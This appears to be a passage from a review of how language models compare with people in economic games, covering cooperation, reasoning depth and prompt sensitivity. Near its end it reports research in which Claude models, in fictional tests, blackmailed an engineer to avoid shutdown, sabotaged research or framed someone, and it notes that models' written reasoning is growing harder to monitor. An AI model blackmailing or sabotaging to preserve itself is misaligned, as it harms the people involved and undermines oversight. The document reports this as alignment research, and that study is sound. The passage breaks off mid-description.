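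o1 and R1 came close to people only where people mostly defected. When another round became more likely, people cooperated up to four times as often, while o1 and R1 still almost always defected. Self-interest doesn't require this. With a 75% chance of another round, defecting against a partner who never forgives gains 35 points now but loses about 90 later, so mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium.

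The reasoning models were both more human and more logical in how similarly they treated equivalent games. A game with no chance of another round is the same as a one-round game, and people treated the two almost identically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of games under one description and 100% under the other, a difference of 62.5 percentage points. The difference was 37.5 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3 points for o1.

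Zheng and colleagues asked every model to explain its choice, so even the standard models did some reasoning in words. This may be why GPT-4o cooperated in 21.9% of one-round games in their study, compared with 95% in Li and Shirado's version, although the payoffs and instructions also differed.

### When players can punish free riders

Reasoning models looked less human in a public goods game with rewards and punishments. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) placed seven copies of a model in a 15-round game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group whose members couldn't. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. In the group with rewards and punishments, a member could then spend a token to give another member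 one token or take three away.

The human figures come from a 2006 experiment that the researchers used as their model.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 (open-weight) | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
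| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Every standard model contributed more than every reasoning model, and the standard models were closer to human behaviour. In one-shot games, by contrast, reasoning often moved models towards human behaviour. The two results are compatible because people contribute nearly everything when they can punish free riders but much less when they can't, so a low contribution is realistic only in a game without sanctions.

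To enforce cooperation, people punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models did the opposite. The reasoning model o3-mini came closest to the human ratio of punishment to reward.

The reasoning model o3-mini contributed more on average as its effort setting rose, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. This is the only comparison in the experiment that isolates the amount of reasoning. The evidence is thin, because the high setting had only one run, in which contributions were mostly either large or very small. Still, it suggests that something other than longer reasoning may explain why o1-mini contributed so little. That model had no standard counterpart in the experiment, and all the reasoning models came from OpenAI.

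### Newer models that reason and cooperate

Some models released since then can reason at length and still cooperate often. In the 20-round prisoner's dilemma run by de Melo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all cooperated in more than half of rounds. GPT-5.2 cooperated more than GPT-4o had, whereas o1 had cooperated less than GPT-4o.

The game explains some of this. In a single round, a model that looks for the selfish answer will defect. Over 20 rounds with a partner who responds to its choices, the same model may find that cooperating earns it more. This would explain why GPT-5.2 never cooperated in the last round with a generous partner, but not why Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can also reason, always did.

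De Melo and colleagues also had the models play a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The reasoning models cooperated almost every time. The older models did so less consistently, so some of their defections in other games may have come from misunderstanding the payoffs. The researchers acknowledge that the two generations differ in training data, scale, RLHF and safety tuning as well as in reasoning, so the experiment can't show which of these raised cooperation.

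DeepSeek R1 also gives reason to doubt a general rule, because its cooperation varied between studies. It never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma and almost never in Zheng and colleagues' version. In Affonso's games, it cooperated in more than a third of rounds, slightly more often than V3.

### Thinking further ahead

Reasoning models more consistently take extra steps when a game requires predicting other players. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) compared 100 sets of answers from each of six closed models with data from earlier human experiments. It estimated the average number of reasoning steps using a variant of level-k reasoning in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the less strategic types, rather than just the type one level below.

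Each cell for a company gives the estimate for its standard model, then for its reasoning model.

| Game | GPT-4 → o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | Gemini 1.5 Flash → 2.0 Flash Thinking | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest, target two-thirds of the average | 2.4 → 4.4 | 2.9 → 4.0 | 0.9 → 2.5 | 0.0 |
| The same with two players | 0.9 → 7.1 | 1.2 → 2.3 | 0.0 → 1.9 | 0.0 |
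| Target four-thirds of the average | 0.0 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Two-player guessing game | not tested → 2.8 | 0.7 → 1.9 | not tested → 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 11-20 money request game | 0.9 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.0 | 3.1 |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for people in the standard beauty contest, for example, runs from 0 to 1.1.

In the guessing game, each player tries to match a multiple of the other's guess, and the two players have different multiples and limits. Suppose the first player must guess between 100 and 900 and aims for half of the second player's guess, which must be between 100 and 500. If the first player expects a random guess, the average is 300, so they answer 150. Kader and Lee left out GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash because neither model could find the best reply even when told the opponent's guess.

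In the usual two-thirds version of the beauty contest, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more steps than people, and the reasoning models took even more. When the instructions left out the number of players, the reasoning models were closer to people than the standard models were. People averaged 3.0 steps, the reasoning models 2.2 to 3.4 and the standard models 0.8 to 1.3. In the guessing game, extra steps brought Claude almost exactly to the human average. In the 11-20 game, OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models were slightly closer to people than their standard models were, but still took about two fewer steps than people.

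The version with a target of four-thirds suggests that familiarity matters too. The logic is the same, except that each step leads up towards 100 instead of down towards 0. Only o1-preview showed any strategic reasoning in this version. Kader and Lee suggest that the training data mostly cover the downward version. Playing ten rounds with feedback also helped the standard models. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually came close to the equilibrium, though more slowly than the reasoning models.

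These pairs don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because each reasoning model is also newer than its standard counterpart. Kader and Lee add that standard models released later may have been trained on the output of reasoning models, which would make the two groups harder to tell apart.

Knowing how to reason about a stated game doesn't guarantee success against a particular opponent. Zheng and colleagues had their six models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that usually repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move it had just beaten. Over 50 rounds, people won an average of 6.4 more rounds than they lost. DeepSeek R1 lost 20.3 more than it won, compared with 5.7 for V3. GPT-4o and o1 both lost about 6 more than they won. Each model played only three matches, so differences of a few rounds mean little, but R1's losses are too heavy to be bad luck.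 The later reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did better, outperforming people in the longer experiment by Wang and colleagues.

### Larger and newer models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, examined size and generation in 12 non-reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For each company, they compared a large model with a smaller one and an older one. They asked 16 questions from classic psychology experiments, 100 times each. None of the questions involved another player. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as judgments of probability.

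One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both parts offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first part and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues count that pattern as human-like and choosing the sure option in both parts as rational.

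| Change in the share of answers (percentage points) | Newer instead of older | Larger instead of smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Preference questions: rational | −23 | −33 |
| Preference questions: human-like | +27 | +22 (not significant) |
| Belief questions: rational | +41 | +24 |
| Belief questions: human-like | −33 | −16 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, usually gave the correct answer on each of the ten belief questions, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. But on five of the six preference questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the human-like answer.

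The comparison by size does not cleanly isolate the effect of size, because some of the paired models differ in other ways. GPT-4o is treated as the smaller version of GPT-4, but it is newer, its size is unpublished and it scores slightly higher on a standard test of knowledge. Google made Gemini 1.5 Flash by distilling the larger Gemini model, so those two also differ in training. According to Bini and colleagues, Llama 3 8B and 70B have similar designs and training data and differ mainly in size, but the size estimates pool this pair with the others. In the beauty contest, larger Llama models usually guessed closer to the equilibrium, which is consistent with the result for beliefs.

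As in the behavioural Turing test, a model can also score as perfectly "human-like" here by always giving the most common human answer. Newer models may therefore have become better at giving that answer without reproducing the variety in people's answers.

Models can become more human in their preferences and more rational in their beliefs because only the beliefs can be factually wrong. A more capable model is more likely to answer a question about probability correctly. Someone who gambles to avoid a loss has made no factual error, even if the choice breaks economists' rules of consistency, so greater capability needn't remove the habit. Training on human writing and human ratings could even strengthen it. Bini and colleagues similarly conjecture that RLHF explains the preferences, and that larger training sets and greater computing capacity explain the beliefs, but they didn't test this.

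Many economic games involve both preferences and predictions about other players. In the ultimatum game, a larger model could give fairness about as much weight as people do and still predict refusals more accurately. In the dictator game, where nobody can refuse, Li and Shirado found that the reasoning version gave less in all four pairs of models. Reasoning can therefore change what looks like a preference. Bini and colleagues had models state their choice before explaining it, so the results don't show whether human-like attitudes to risk would remain if the models reasoned first.

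## How much of the difference comes from the prompt?

Changing the prompt can reverse which of two models looks more human. But different prompts can't explain most of the differences described so far, because researchers usually gave every model in a study the same text. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5% after receiving the same rules. We can't tell from a single prompt whether the gap would be as large, or even in the same direction, with other wording.

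### Shared shifts and separate reactions

A new wording of the prompt may shift all models' behaviour by about the same amount, or it may shift some much more than others. Even a shared shift can change which model is closest to people. Suppose people cooperate 40% of the time, Model A 70% and Model B 45%, so B is closer to people. If a new wording lowers both models' rates by 25 points, A still cooperates more than B, but A is now 5 points from people and B is 20 points away.

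If rewording the prompt changes only one model's behaviour, the gap between the models changes, so no single figure describes it.

Wording also affects people, though not always in the same way as it affects models. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added details to moral dilemmas that psychologists know to shift human judgment, such as an emotional element or a relationship between the people involved. Nearly all 22 models tested became more willing to break a moral rule, but the details that affected them most differed from those that most affected people. A human baseline collected with one wording may therefore be a poor standard for a model tested with another.

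### The same game in different words

The clearest case of wording reversing the order of two models comes from a game of claims and challenges in which players can bluff. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the same incentives as a story about claiming and challenging, as a formal mechanism and as a bare list of payoffs. Of the two closed models, Claude Haiku bluffed 59%, 59% and 58% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 8%, 67% and 65%. Claude therefore bluffed more than GPT-4o mini with the story but less with the other two descriptions. Each model played only ten games with each wording, but a change from 8% to 67% is hard to attribute to chance.

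In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories they wrote about high-stakes conflicts. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Each model played each story once against a copy of itself. In the stories structured as a prisoner's dilemma, both sides cooperated 98% of the time with Claude 4.5 Opus and 2% with Grok 4.1 Fast, a closed model from xAI.

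When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, most of this variety disappeared. On average, the models defected, which is the equilibrium strategy, about 91% of the time. A researcher who used only the bare version would conclude that models are very similar to each other and more selfish than people, who defect on strangers about 63% of the time.

Keeping the story and adding numerical payoffs had a smaller effect, which varied by model. The share of games with the best joint outcome fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. It fell by 15 to 30 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open-weight models. It hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. Adding numbers therefore generally tended to make play more selfish, but fewer than half of the models accounted for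 most of the average drop.

The models also ranked very differently in the stories than in Affonso's neutral ten-round games. In the first round of Affonso's games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 86.9%. In Cobben and colleagues' dilemmas, both copies of GPT-5 Nano cooperated 49% of the time and both copies of Gemini 3 Pro 9% of the time. These dilemmas had no later rounds, which could explain Gemini's defection, since it also stopped cooperating in Affonso's last rounds. But that can't explain why GPT-5 Nano cooperated so much more, so the stories themselves are the likelier cause.

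Some differences between models remain when the prompt's cover story changes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their public goods game as a community project in which members made investments. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.8 of its 20 tokens, compared with 18.7 in the original. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before, but still far less than Llama. The researchers ran the new version only once for each model, but the gap between these two was too large for a moderate change to reverse their order.

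### Larger numbers and one-line personas

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game's equilibria and best replies unchanged, so a purely strategic player should behave the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Five models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, framed as a criminal interrogation, and had to keep their penalties low. The largest penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. Each model was also given a one-line persona prompt, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

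| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation rate across ten payoff scales | Effect of the cooperative persona, no penalty above 1 (points) | Effect of the cooperative persona, larger penalties (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B (open-weight) | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
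| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

(The last two columns give cooperation under the cooperative persona minus cooperation under the selfish one.)

Part of the ranking held at every scale, because Gemini's lowest cooperation rate was about the same as GPT-5.4 Nano's highest and well above any rate from Claude or Qwen. Grok's position changed with the units, from the least cooperative of the five models at one scale to the most cooperative at another.

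Han and colleagues separated the effect of scale that the models shared from each model's own reaction to scale. The model-specific reactions accounted for three times as much variation as the shared effect, and Grok produced most of the shared effect. Most of the overall variation came from differences between models and differences in how each model responded to the prompt's language.

The persona results are stranger. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish at every penalty size, while Claude and Gemini did so only when the penalties were small. One possible reason is that the prompt told an interrogation story, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police. That would not explain why Claude and Gemini reversed when the penalties grew, and Han and colleagues leave the cause open. Their experiment had no human participants, and every condition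 used a persona, so the rates do not show how the models play by default.

The most cooperative language also differed from model to model. Part of this may come from the translations, since the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but asked the player to maximise a reward. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), an earlier study with a related method, reports that GPT-4o was extremely sensitive to language, while Mistral's model behaved consistently across languages. In that study, Claude stayed cooperative even when the prompt told it to be selfish. Translation had also changed GPT-4's choices in the 11-20 game, so a ranking based on English prompts may not hold for users who write in another language.

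### Personas, dialogue and answer formats

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* includes human data for comparison. Wang and colleagues tested the closed GPT-4o and three open-weight models (DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on two sets of tasks.

In the first set, a player divided 100 points 25 times, either between two risky assets or between themselves and another person. The value of a point changed each time. The researchers scored how consistent the 25 choices were, with 1 meaning that they fit stable preferences perfectly. In the standard version, the model received one question at a time, with the earlier ones still in view, and could answer with any numbers. In one variation, the researchers put all 25 questions into one prompt. In another, they offered 21 fixed options for each question.

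| Consistency score (risky assets / sharing) | One question at a time | All 25 at once | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

In comparable experiments, human averages run from 0.881 to 0.980 for risky assets and from 0.860 to 0.967 for sharing.

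The prompt format changed which models were closest to human consistency. With one question about risky assets at a time, Llama and Qwen fell within the human range, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek were more consistent than people. With all 25 questions in one prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek were still about 0.02 above the range, but Llama was 0.04 below it and Qwen 0.14 below, so the two larger models were now closer. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives a model less chance to reason through the decisions one after another, which seems to matter more for small models.

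None of the 14 personas tested significantly changed any model's consistency. Eight were based on age, sex, education or ethnicity, and six on occupation. The models' choices may still have changed, because a cautious player and a reckless one can be equally consistent. Even the standard prompt included instructions for the model to act as a human decision maker and, in the task with risky assets, to maximise its payoff.

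Personas had more effect in the second set of tasks, which came from Mei and colleagues' study. These were the dictator game, both roles in the ultimatum game, the public goods game and a risk game in which a player earns money by opening boxes but loses it if one of them holds a bomb. With no persona, GPT-4o always accepted ultimatum offers as low as $1, far below what people demand. It still passed the behavioural Turing test in all the games, while DeepSeek and Qwen each failed one and Llama failed two.

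Adding a persona significantly changed the choices in 36% of the 280 comparisons. Personas had an effect most often when the model was responding to an ultimatum offer (52% of comparisons) and least often in the public goods game (12.5%). Occupations changed choices in 48% of comparisons, and the other personas in 26%. The occupation prompts also listed the duties of the job, so the extra text may have contributed to the difference.

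Offering multiple-choice answers instead of asking an open question changed the choices in 11 of 20 comparisons (55%), with changes in all four models. The answer format may therefore matter at least as much as the persona (36%), although the difference could be due to chance.

These percentages show how often a change was statistically significant, not how large it was. GPT-4o and DeepSeek gave nearly the same answer every time, so even a shift of a dollar or two could be significant. Llama's answers varied almost as much as people's, so a shift of the same size might not be. The percentages therefore can't show that one of these models is more sensitive to prompts than another.

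### Does the model understand the game?

A model that misreads the payoffs may look irrational, generous or human by accident. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments in game theory*, by Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), includes a check for this. The researchers reused 121 two-option games from an experiment with more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 and mutual defection 5, but the payoffs for a lone cooperator and a lone defector varied. Some games were prisoner's dilemmas, and in others cooperating was better whatever the other player did. Three small open-weight models played each game 20 times, without personas.

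The researchers got answers from the models in four ways, each more elaborate than the last:

1. The model gave only the letter of its choice.
2. The model wrote a long answer, and Qwen, acting as a separate reader, picked out the choice.
3. The prompt also told the model to group the four outcomes by its own choice and compare the payoffs.
4. Qwen also checked each answer for wrong arithmetic, misunderstood rules or a choice that contradicted the reasoning, and the model replayed the game if the answer failed.

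Llama's choices looked almost random with the first method and very human with the fourth. The table shows the fourth method's results, with correlations across the 121 games.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| People | 48% | | 0.78 |

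Llama and Qwen were about equally far from people's average cooperation rate, at 8 and 9 points. But Llama cooperated in much the same games as people did, while Qwen followed the equilibrium.

The conclusion that Llama is the most human-like of the three depends on the method. Qwen's choices were not entirely random even when it answered with a single letter. With the second method, Qwen's choices showed a clear pattern, while Llama's were only beginning to show one. A researcher who stopped at the second method might have ranked Qwen first.

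The researchers also adjusted the rules until the answers made sense. They removed words such as "opponent" and "cooperate", which seemed to trigger memorised game theory, and added a statement that beating the other player earned nothing. Without that statement, models sometimes defected to win, even in games where this cost both players money. Some apparent selfishness in other studies could have the same cause.

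This tuning makes the match with people less surprising than it seems. The researchers chose the final wording of the third and fourth methods by how much cooperation it produced in games where cooperating was the only sensible choice, which are also the games where people cooperate most. In making these choices, they relied on the performance or errors of Llama and Mistral, not Qwen.

The reasoning steps in the prompt may have steered models towards a human way of deciding. They group outcomes by the player's own choice, which makes it easy to see the best and worst that each option can bring. Many people in the original experiment seem to have decided this way. To find an equilibrium, a player has to group outcomes by the other player's choice. Even with this prompt, Qwen ended up close to the equilibrium.

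The check is useful but imperfect. Qwen judged all three models, including itself. The researchers switched the check off for games that kept producing faulty answers, so in some games up to a quarter of the answers went unchecked. The models also had to replay after faulty reasoning, but people only had to pick a colour on a tablet, so the human data include choices based on mistakes.

### Asking for a prediction first

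A model may also recognise its partner's strategy but fail to act on it. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), for example, GPT-4 played ten rounds of the battle of the sexes, where two players gain only by choosing the same option, but each gains more from a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 faced a program that took turns, it kept choosing its own preferred option and so matched its partner only half the time.

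When asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 got the alternating pattern right from the fifth round onwards. The researchers then asked it to make this prediction before choosing its own move, and it began to take turns, also from the fifth round.

An experiment with 195 people compared ordinary GPT-4 with the version that predicted first. In the battle of the sexes, people coordinated more often with the predicting version and earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's earnings did not clearly change. People were also more likely to believe the predicting version was human.

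Other changes to the prompt made little difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 kept defecting against a partner who had defected once and then cooperated. Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the order of the options, the cover story and the currency, and GPT-4 still did this in nearly every version. But when the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again, as people do when told the same. Unlike a new label, that information gives a reason to interpret the defection differently.

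Only GPT-4 was asked for a prediction, so the experiment can't show whether asking would have helped other models equally. It might have, since a similar request raised earnings by similar amounts for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game. The request didn't change how those three models ranked by closeness to human earnings. But it did change how they ranked by closeness to the human rate of choosing to work, with DeepSeek overtaking GPT-4.1.

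### One instruction, different reactions

Moral dilemmas can directly test whether models from different companies follow the same instruction equally. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave OpenAI models 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, in which saving several people means sacrificing one. They then told the models to decide by the number of lives saved, to refuse to trade one life for others, or to balance the two principles. These dilemmas are not economic games, and nobody's payoff depends on predicting another player.

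Without instructions, the models were more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several. GPT-3.5 responded to the instructions but often refused to decide. GPT-4 essentially ignored the instruction not to trade lives. The reasoning model o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the two principles.

The version published in 2026 adds one model from each of four other providers. According to its abstract, which the economist Alvin Roth (2026) reproduces in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched people most closely and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to instructions. The open-weight Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly favoured saving the larger number and responded little to instructions to do otherwise.

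How closely a model matches people by default is therefore separate from how easily a prompt can change its behaviour. If this also holds in games, an instruction to play like a person would bring some models closer to human behaviour and leave others unchanged. Results from the ultimatum game hint at this pattern, since repeating the request for a human answer raised Claude Opus 4.1's offers by about 20 points but did not change GPT-5.1's.

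### What a fair comparison should report

Published experiments often differ in basic settings. Of the 12 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, three used a temperature of 0 and five used 1, and only four reported how many answers were invalid.

Temperature has a predictable effect when a model answers with a single word. At temperature *T*, the odds of one answer over another become

odds at temperature 1, raised to the power 1/*T*

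A model that cooperates 80% of the time at temperature 1 would cooperate 99% of the time at 0.3, because the lower temperature raises the odds of cooperating from 4 to 1 to about 102 to 1. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, their default temperatures were 1 and 0.3, so the two models could look different at those settings even if their preferences were identical. If a model reasons before choosing, the temperature affects every word of the reasoning, and this calculation no longer gives the cooperation rate.

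Temperature doesn't explain all the differences between the models. GPT-4o's choices varied much less at a temperature of 1 than Llama's did at 0.6, and varying the temperature between 0 and 1 didn't change any of the four models' consistency scores.

The table lists the minimum that researchers should keep the same for every model, as far as possible, and report.

| Setting | What to report | Why it matters |
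|---|---|---|
| Model version | The full identifier, and whether access was through an API or a consumer product | Models with similar names can play very differently |
| Date | When the researchers collected the answers | Claude 3 Sonnet's choices in the 11-20 game changed within six months; providers withdrew two models before Cobben and colleagues could retest them |
| Prompt | The full text, including the system prompt, persona, language, cover story, labels and order of options, and whether earlier answers stayed in view | A new description reversed the order of two models in the bluffing game |
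| Answer format | Open or multiple choice, how the researchers extracted the choice, and what they did with invalid answers | Han and colleagues recorded an answer as defection after three unreadable replies, which can only lower the cooperation rate |
| Sampling | Temperature, any random seed and the number of runs | Default temperatures differ between models |
| Reasoning | Whether reasoning was on, the effort setting, any limit on length, and whether the prompt asked for reasoning | Writing out its reasoning cut GPT-4o's cooperation from 96% to 33% in one public goods game |

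Using the same prompt for every model makes a comparison fair only for that prompt. To generalize about the models, researchers need to repeat the comparison with several wordings, and preferably test people with the same ones. Some settings can't be matched across all models. For example, Engel and colleagues could not set a temperature for o3-mini, so they could only report this difference from the older models.

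## What can outsiders learn about causes when training is secret?

Outsiders can sometimes rule out an explanation for how a closed model plays, but they can rarely confirm one. They can fine-tune some closed models, and in one experiment, GPT-4o never reciprocated cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma after fine-tuning on 400 examples. Late training can therefore produce differences as large as those between companies' models, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused those differences. The experiments that come closest to an answer used Anthropic's unreleased models and tested blackmail and sabotage instead of economic games.

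### Comparing companies and versions

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's constitution-based training gives its models stronger and more consistent habits than the RLHF that other companies use. The evidence comes from the models' written reasoning. Affonso converted 41,520 passages into lists of numbers, based on the words in each passage, and checked whether models from the same company ended up close together. Each model received a silhouette score:

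score = (distance to the nearest other company's models − distance to its own company's models) / the larger of the two distances

A positive score means a model writes most like others from its own company. Anthropic's six models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's averaged −0.60. With Anthropic left out, models from the same company were no closer to one another than to models from other companies.

These scores measure a shared way of writing, which a company's models can have without cooperating equally often. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time and the frontier Claude models about 70%, yet all had positive scores. The comparison also favours Anthropic, because its six models come from two successive generations and include one model counted twice, with thinking on and off. OpenAI's eight range from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4.

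According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic uses RLHF as well as a constitution, so the contrast between the two is not clear-cut either.

Affonso accepts that observational data can't identify the cause. Claude and GPT models may differ in their pretraining data, their size, their rewards, and whether the developer distilled them (trained them on a larger model's output). The companies don't publish these settings. Even if each difference simply added or subtracted a fixed amount of cooperation, separating their effects would take at least five models with known and suitably varied settings. If each effect depended on the others, it could take 16 models, one for every combination.

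Comparing versions from one company holds more things constant. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic changed its alignment training substantially between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and has used the new methods in every model since. These include training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out shortly before the change. Combining this timing with the cooperation rates gives a rough before-and-after comparison.

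| Model | Alignment methods | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperation, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier | 69.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | New | 70.4% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | New | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | 71.5% | 56.9% |

Average cooperation hardly changed, so the new methods can't be the main reason Claude cooperates more than most models. An earlier form of constitution-based training might be the main reason, since Anthropic described the approach in 2022.

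Last-round cooperation, however, rose by at least 24 percentage points. This would fit Affonso's idea that training taught Claude to value cooperation even when it no longer brings a benefit. But Opus 4.5 belongs to a higher tier than Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4.6 to a later generation, so other changes could have had the same effect. Also, only one model represents the earlier methods.

Comparing versions of a model is more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate was 20 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, so a fixed trait of Google's approach can't explain both rates.

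A model's written reasoning may give outsiders some evidence about causes. Affonso, for example, cites Claude's references to fairness in the last round. But this evidence may be getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's researchers can also examine the activity inside their models, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

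### What can the companies' documents show?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and conduct, and says it directly shapes Claude's behaviour. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) describe it as a 20,000-word text that Anthropic uses in both supervised and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI measures compliance by writing prompts aimed at particular clauses and checking whether the model's answers follow those clauses.

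Such documents are useful evidence of what a developer wanted, but much less useful for predicting how a model will play a game, because the aims in them can conflict. For example, a document might say that a model should treat other people fairly and also serve its user well. In an ultimatum game played for a user, an even split might satisfy the first aim, while an offer of 40% would probably earn the user more. An outsider could predict the offer from the document only if it ranked the two aims and training had taught the model that ranking.

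Anthropic published this version of the constitution in January 2026, after it had released Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so the text that shaped those models may have been different. Also, a statement of values that covers a whole family of models can't by itself explain why some of them cooperate more than others.

### Does training on such documents change behaviour?

Unlike outsiders, Kutasov and colleagues had access to closed models and their base models, and they controlled the training. They were trying to fix a failure that Anthropic had found in Claude 4. In fictional scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

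Most of the experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

| Further training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| The same approach with almost three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

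The advice was the most efficient training material, achieving with 3 million tokens what the larger set of scenarios achieved with 85 million. Its quality mattered a lot. Misbehaviour returned to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

In the advice examples, the model only discusses a user's dilemma, whereas in the tests it faces a dilemma itself and can act. This result makes it more plausible that training on ordinary conversation also carries over to choices in economic games, as Affonso's explanation requires.

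Training on documents also had an effect. The researchers trained a base model on texts about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then on general conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through a later stage of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result with a different kind of document. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of the closed o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices, another on 230,000 about AIs that make bad ones, and the third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training but no safety training.

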